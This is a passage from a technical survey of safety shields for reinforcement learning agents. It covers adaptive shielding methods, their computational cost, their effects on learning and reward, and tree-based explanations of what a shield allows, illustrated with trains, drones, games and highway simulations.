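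Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, obtain a bound for the whole run. They argue that some earlier adaptive shields can express only a few kinds of uncertainty, such as a disturbance of limited size or a choice among a handful of models, and that others don't provide "rigorous end-to-end guarantees under assumptions that can be easily validated".

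Feng and colleagues illustrate the second failing with methods based on Gaussian processes, a statistical technique for estimating unknown functions, but the criticism also applies to Pranger's work. Neither the 2020 nor the 2022 method has a guarantee that connects the data to the safety of the agent's actions. The first criticism fits less well, since the 2020 counts can represent any probabilities over the listed outcomes. Feng and colleagues also object that most methods that analyse safety at runtime offer guarantees for only a limited number of steps. This applies to the 2022 shields, which looked two steps ahead. The 2020 shields looked ahead without limit, but they computed only an average cost.

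Feng and colleagues have an expert write the system's equations with symbols for the unknown quantities, and prove safety once for all their possible values. In one example, a train must stop before a given point. If the driver commands an acceleration *u*, the train actually accelerates at θ*u* + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield uses a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ to calculate the train's weakest possible braking. Suppose the train travels at 20 m/s and the strongest braking command is 1 m/s². If θ is at least 0.8 and φ at most 0.2, full braking slows the train by at least 0.6 m/s², so the shield must reserve 20²/(2 · 0.6) ≈ 333 metres to stop. If measurements later raise the bound on θ to 0.95 and lower the bound on φ to 0.05, 222 metres are enough.

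The measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small probability of being wrong. The user sets a limit on the total probability of error, for example one in a million, and each update based on measurements uses up part of it. Once the limit is reached, the bounds stay as they are. The software must also choose which measurements to combine without using their values, because otherwise it could keep only the readings that make the brakes look strong. Feng and colleagues prove that, under these rules, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 minus the limit.

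The proof holds only in a "compatible" environment, where the equations cover everything the train can do and the measurement noise follows the stated distribution. The guarantee therefore still depends on a model, but less than before. The expert no longer has to know how well the brakes work, but must still know that braking follows this equation.

### When the environment changes after the shield has learned

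Feng and colleagues' bounds on fixed quantities such as θ can only become tighter. If the brakes wear out after the software has measured them, a bound that was correct becomes false, and the shield reserves too little distance. Pranger's discounting follows changes but never accumulates enough evidence for a firm bound. Getting a firm bound that also follows changes requires knowing how fast the environment can change. For a train on a track of unknown slope, Feng and colleagues assume that the slope's effect on the train changes by at most a known amount per metre, so the software can loosen its bound as the train moves away from the last measurement. Brorholt and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the environment doesn't change.

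In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) consider robots whose friction, mass or other hidden properties change between episodes. They train a set of neural networks before deployment. At runtime, the software predicts the next state as a weighted sum of the networks' outputs and fits the weights to recent observations, which is fast and needs no retraining. The shield then rejects actions whose predicted results come too close to a hazard.

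The safety margin comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses past prediction errors to set a limit on the next one. With 99 past errors and an accepted failure rate of 5%, the limit is the 95th smallest error. The next error stays within this limit with at least 95% probability, provided that every ordering of the errors is equally likely. A sudden change in friction violates that condition, because the errors after it are larger than those before. An adaptive version of the method adjusts the limit over time for such cases.

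In simulated robot tasks with hidden properties not seen in training, Kwon and colleagues report a better trade-off between reward and safety than earlier methods achieved. But their safety target is weaker than a shield's usual one. It limits the long-run average rate of unsafe steps, so a limit of 0.01 allows one unsafe step in a hundred indefinitely. Their bound also depends on the prediction error, which may be large if the new dynamics are unlike any combination of the building blocks.

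All these methods adjust numbers within a fixed description of the environment. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, change the description itself. They remark that TEMPEST and related work adapt to different kinds of shield or recover from an agent's mistakes, "rather than necessarily revising the environment assumptions". This describes the tool fairly, but they don't cite the 2020 paper, whose method did revise its model at runtime. That method revised only probabilities and cut-offs, while Georgescu and colleagues' method can allow for an event that the designers had ruled out.

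One of their examples is a pump in a mine. It must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which could explode. The designers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the shield can't satisfy both rules, and its behaviour is undefined. A monitor detects the broken assumption and pauses the agent, and a program then weakens the assumption until it fits what happened. If the shield can no longer satisfy all the rules, the program weakens those too. In this example, the weakened rule requires the pump to run at high water only if there is no methane.

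In tests where both dangers could occur together, the repaired shield complied in every episode, and a fixed shield with the original two rules complied in none. But Georgescu and colleagues measured compliance against the weakened rules, so an episode may count as a success even if the mine floods while there is methane. Someone has to decide that the specification should prefer a flood to an explosion, because observing the environment cannot settle that.

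A repair also comes only after the assumption has failed, so the agent has to survive the first failure. In the second test, an agent steered a submarine in the video game Seaquest. The designers assumed that the submarine used one unit of oxygen per step, but once the supply had fallen to 48 units, it used two. The submarine ran out of oxygen in every episode with the original shield and in none with the repaired one. Georgescu and colleagues chose 48 units so that the agent could still keep to the original rules. Surfacing from the greatest depth takes 23 steps and uses 46 units at the faster rate. The original shield could have let the submarine be at the bottom with only 30 units left, since surfacing from there uses 23 units at the old rate. If the rate had doubled at that point, no repair could have brought the submarine up in time.

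## What do shields cost in computation, exploration and performance?

An adaptive shield is only as current as its last recomputation, so computation time matters. For a probabilistic shield, Könighofer and colleagues give a running time that grows only linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. But each feature added to a model multiplies the number of states, and a realistic model needs many features.

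### How quickly the states multiply

The traffic model from 2020 has five features: the lengths of the four queues at a crossing and the controller's current command. With queue lengths cut off at *k*, each queue has *k* + 1 possible lengths, so with two possible commands the model has 2(*k* + 1)⁴ states. Pranger and colleagues timed the computation on a desktop computer for different cut-offs, with a limit of 900 seconds. They compared their method with an older one by Avni and colleagues, including Pranger.

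| Cut-off *k* | States | Time if the controller is an opponent | Time if the controller follows probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,250 | 1.5 s | 0.063 s |
| 9 | 20,000 | 632 s | 0.158 s |
| 10 | 29,282 | no result | 0.224 s |
| 30 | 1,847,042 | no result | 15.5 s |

The time in the last column grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. Between *k* = 9 and *k* = 30, the states increase 92-fold and the time 98-fold. Adding features increases the number of states more than raising a cut-off does. Each road in the experiment has two lanes, which the model counts together. Counting them separately would give eight queues and, at *k* = 9, 200 million states instead of 20,000.

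At *k* = 9, the older method takes 4,000 times as long as the newer one. The older method treats the controller as an opponent that may issue whatever command is worst for the shield, so the software has to improve the shield's strategy and the controller's in turn. Pranger and colleagues assume that the controller's commands follow probabilities the software can estimate. This turns the game into an MDP, where the software only has to find the shield's strategy. The two programs also use different algorithms, so the assumption may not explain the whole gap. An opponent doesn't always make the calculation slow, since the safety game behind the absolute guarantee has an opponent but no probabilities, and takes only linear time to solve.

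In the traffic simulations, the faster shields performed as well as the older ones. With a safety specification, the assumption could be a bigger drawback, because the guarantee would then depend on an estimate of the controller's usual behavior.

Pranger and colleagues also keep their models small by giving each junction its own shield. At *k* = 9, six separate models have 120,000 states in total, while a joint model of the six junctions would have 20,000⁶, or about 6 · 10²⁵. But each shield's model leaves out how its green light affects the next junction.

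### Billions of states, in pieces

In a 2025 article, Könighofer and colleagues say that shielding can handle environments "with billions of states". A year later, Pranger and Könighofer write that TEMPEST's current methods restrict shielded RL "to small state spaces". The statements are compatible because the first is about the size of the environment and the second is about the size of the model that the software can analyse at once.

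The 2025 article takes its figure from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the 2018 paper that introduced relative thresholds. The agent in that paper played Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. A full model of the classic maze has about 10⁵⁰ states, largely because it records which dots are left. Leaving out the dots, which don't affect safety, reduces this to about 10¹². For each decision that Pac-Man might face, the software checked small models of the next ten steps, with roughly a million states each, rather than analysing all 10¹² states together. It ignored ghosts too far away to arrive in time. The largest maze needed 269,426 checks, which took about five and a half hours on a single processor core.

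TEMPEST uses "explicit-state" models, which means it stores every state and transition individually. Memory therefore limits the size of each model, and anyone shielding a larger environment has to split it into smaller models. Jansen and colleagues' method of splitting depends on a short horizon. Pac-Man can reach only a small part of the maze in ten steps, but with an unbounded horizon each model could grow to include everything he can ever reach. Their method therefore doesn't make an absolute guarantee practical to compute for environments of that size.

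They also calculated the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results as if the risks were independent, which can understate the danger. Suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor and a ghost is approaching from each end. He could escape either ghost alone by running the other way, so both separate risks are zero and the calculated combined risk is also zero, even though he is trapped. Jansen and colleagues report that in mazes with three or four ghosts, the shield could not stop the ghosts from encircling Pac-Man before he finished the game, and they mention the ten-step horizon. A longer horizon would not fully solve the problem if the software still considered one ghost at a time. With one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With four ghosts in the largest maze, the agent won no games with or without the shield, although the shield raised its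 average score from −129 to 340.

Another way to save computation is to analyse only the situations that arise. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, computed shields during a two-player game of Snake. While the snake moved along a corridor, the software calculated the risks at the next crossing. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second, but the time grew exponentially with the horizon and averaged more than ten seconds at nearly 30 steps. The method has no guaranteed maximum time, so the agent must be able to wait for the result, which is easier for a warehouse robot than for a drone in a crosswind.

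Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic model checking to TEMPESTPY. Symbolic methods describe sets of states by formulas or compact diagrams instead of listing each state. For example, the condition "at least five cars are waiting in the north" covers half of the 20,000 traffic states at *k* = 9. Symbolic methods save a lot of memory if the dangerous states follow a simple pattern, but less if they don't or if almost every state has a different risk, as may happen with a probabilistic shield.

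### The work of building a model

Faster software would still need a model, and Pranger and Könighofer name modelling as one of the main reasons RL researchers have rarely used shields. Researchers have to know a language such as PRISM, which many don't, and decide which details to leave out. Automatic translation removes this work only for the grid worlds that Pranger and Könighofer's library covers.

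Rieder and colleagues show how hard this can be even for specialists. They modelled a highway simulator in which a car must keep at least 20 metres from other vehicles. In the version with three lanes and variable speed, the car's speed after a lane change also depends on its previous action, so the model had to record that action too. The resulting shield was a table of 232,216 entries, compared with 8,355 for three lanes at a fixed speed. Although the threshold was zero and the horizon unbounded, the shielded car crashed a few times during training, which Rieder and colleagues attribute to inaccuracies in the model. The simulator's code is open for anyone to read, and a real motorway would be much harder to model.

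Three further complications make both the modelling and the computation harder.

- **Partial observation.** If the drone's sensors cannot always tell which cell it is in, the shield has to work with the set of states that fit the observations so far, and a model with *n* states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 such sets. For a probabilistic shield it also matters how likely each state in the set is. Könighofer and colleagues note that computing policies for these models is hard or even undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. The cautious shields mentioned earlier avoid this by approximating, at the price of blocking some safe actions.
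- **Continuous states.** Real positions and speeds are not whole numbers. One solution is to divide their range into cells and treat each cell as a state, but an action must then be safe from every point in the cell. Smaller cells make the shield less cautious and the model larger. With three coordinates for position and three for velocity, halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by 2⁶ = 64.
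- **Several agents.** Five drones on the article's 6 × 6 grid have 36⁵, or about 60 million, combinations of positions, and 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations of moves in each. A central shield has to consider them all. Separate shields avoid this but must work without full knowledge of what the others will do, and most verification problems in such distributed settings are undecidable. Researchers have nevertheless built shields of both kinds.

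### What a shield does to learning

A shield does not change safe actions, so an agent that never tries anything unsafe behaves as it would without one. In a 2025 article, Könighofer and colleagues say that shields often speed up learning, because the agent wastes no time on dangerous parts of the environment. They also warn that shields can slow learning, because visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task.

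Rieder and colleagues trained an agent to cross a frozen lake with holes, where each move had a 5% chance of going in the wrong direction. Without a shield, the agent stayed in the safe area near the start and never learned to reach the goal, but with one it learned to cross. The shield restricted the agent's actions but led it to explore more of the lake, presumably because it fell in less often and so didn't learn to avoid the ice near the holes altogether.

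The Snake experiments of 2022 show the opposite effect. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues trained one agent without a shield and three with different shields. Two of these also gave the agent a penalty of 100 points for every action they blocked, so that it could learn what was dangerous. All three shielded agents earned more reward during training. Each agent then played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without:

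| Training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

The agents trained with a shield depended on it. They had rarely collided, so they had little reason to learn how to avoid collisions, and the penalties only partly made up for this. The researchers suggest that a penalty for an action that might lead to a collision several moves later is harder to learn from than the collision itself. They conclude that the shield has to stay in place after training. An operator therefore has to keep the model accurate for as long as the agent is in use.

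Post-shields can also distort what the agent learns. Suppose the drone chooses to fly east into a building, the shield sends it north instead, and it then earns a reward. If the learning algorithm credits the reward to "east", the agent learns to prefer the action that would have made it crash. The 2025 article recommends crediting the action the drone actually took. Replacing actions can still slow exploration, so the article suggests choosing a replacement similar to the original, or the agent's second choice. A pre-shield avoids the credit problem because the agent itself picks the action.

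### Convergence needs a fixed shield

Some learning algorithms provably converge to the best policy in any MDP. According to Könighofer and colleagues, they still converge with a shield, as long as its restrictions and corrections don't change over time. This is because a fixed shield and the environment together form another MDP. For example, if a post-shield always replaces east with north in cell 4A, then for the agent, choosing east there has the same effects as choosing north. The algorithm converges to the best policy that the shield permits, which may earn less reward than the best policy overall.

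When an adaptive shield changes, the agent faces a different MDP. For example, the old shield may have replaced "east" with "north" while the new one allows "east", so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The convergence result therefore applies only once the shield stops changing. The learned shields of 2022 changed after every 1,000 training episodes, so they would have to stop changing first. The traffic shields may never stop, because the software keeps discounting old observations. Pranger and colleagues acknowledge that this hinders the convergence of the estimated probabilities unless the discount factor approaches 1 over time. The traffic-light controllers in their experiments were not learning, so the changing shields did not disrupt any learning.

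The 2025 article's list of shield characteristics includes convergence and the ability to loosen or tighten the threshold as the agent improves, but a user cannot rely on both at once. Losing the convergence guarantee may matter little in practice, since deep RL algorithms, including the one used in the drone experiments, generally have no such guarantee even without a shield.

### The price of a strict threshold

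How much reward an agent loses by using a shield depends on the threshold and the environment. In the 2025 article's first drone experiment, the shield assumed that a second drone was trying to cause a collision, and allowed no risk. Averaged over five runs, the agents with and without a shield ended up with similar rewards, but the shielded agent got there in a fraction of the time and never crashed. The shield didn't reduce the final reward because avoiding the other drone was the hard part of the task, and the shield handled it.

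In the second experiment, the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone at each step, and the shields looked 20 steps ahead. With δ = 0.03 or 0.05, the drone could still fly between the buildings, only slightly farther from the walls. It learned faster and earned more reward than the drone without a shield. With δ = 0, it had to fly all the way around a building, which lowered its final reward. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes, so the user has to choose between a shorter route and a safer one.

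Pranger and Könighofer's grid worlds show that a strict threshold need not reduce reward much. Beside the lava, where the agent had a 10% chance of sliding north or south on the slippery tiles, even the stricter of the two shields led to high rewards early in training. Against the patrolling adversary, the agent without a shield kept getting caught and earned little reward throughout. A strict shield sacrifices little performance if a safe route is nearly as good as the risky one. The drone's windy city had no such route, since the only one without risk was a long detour.

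All of these experiments are small simulations, and they give the shielded agent an advantage because it benefits from an accurate model of the environment, while the unshielded agent has to learn everything by trial and error. The results show that this knowledge helps. To show that a shield is the best way to use it, the researchers would have to compare shields with other methods that have access to the same model.

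### Explaining what a shield does

A shield can also be hard to understand. Rieder and colleagues point out that a lookup table lists the allowed actions for each state without giving reasons. A decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of simple questions, is easier to follow. But a shield often allows several actions in the same state, and a tree that reproduces every combination of allowed actions can become too large to read.

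They therefore divide the explanation into three levels, which they illustrate with a car approaching an obstacle:

1. The first tree shows how risky the situation is. At a distance of between 3 and 10 metres, the state is "critical", meaning that some actions are safe and others are not.
2. The second tree shows which actions the shield allows. If the obstacle is less than 5 metres away, the car may only brake.
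3. The third tree shows what could happen after a forbidden action. If the car keeps its speed, it will be so close after one step that even braking cannot prevent a violation.

For a probabilistic shield, the third tree collects the most likely paths to disaster until their total probability exceeds the threshold. In the frozen lake example, the paths that followed a move north from one position had a total probability of 0.08, above the threshold of 0.075.

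For the hardest highway task, the shield's table of 232,216 entries shrank to a single tree with 555 nodes, or to a first-level tree with 57 nodes and second-level trees averaging 45 nodes. The trees reproduce the shield's decisions exactly and took seconds to compute. Dividing the trees into levels added little in simpler tasks. With two lanes and a fixed speed, a single tree for the whole shield had 7 nodes, as many as the first-level tree alone.

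Small trees also depend on the user giving the software useful quantities. Rieder and colleagues supplied, for example, the distance to the nearest hole and the distance a car needs to brake. They found that the highway tree could be much smaller with further quantities for a few special cases, but choosing these requires detailed knowledge of the task. On lakes where holes covered 20% of the area, the trees kept growing as the lakes got larger.

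Rieder and colleagues measure how understandable a shield is by the number of nodes in its trees, and leave a study with users to future work. A smaller tree is probably easier to read, but people may still not be able to use it to predict what the system will do. The trees show which actions the shield allows, but not why the agent's neural network picks one of them. Any mistakes in the model also carry over to the trees. In the highway task where the shielded car crashed, the trees would have shown the fatal action as safe. An engineer might spot such a mistake more easily in a tree than in a table with 232,216 entries, and the user study could test this.
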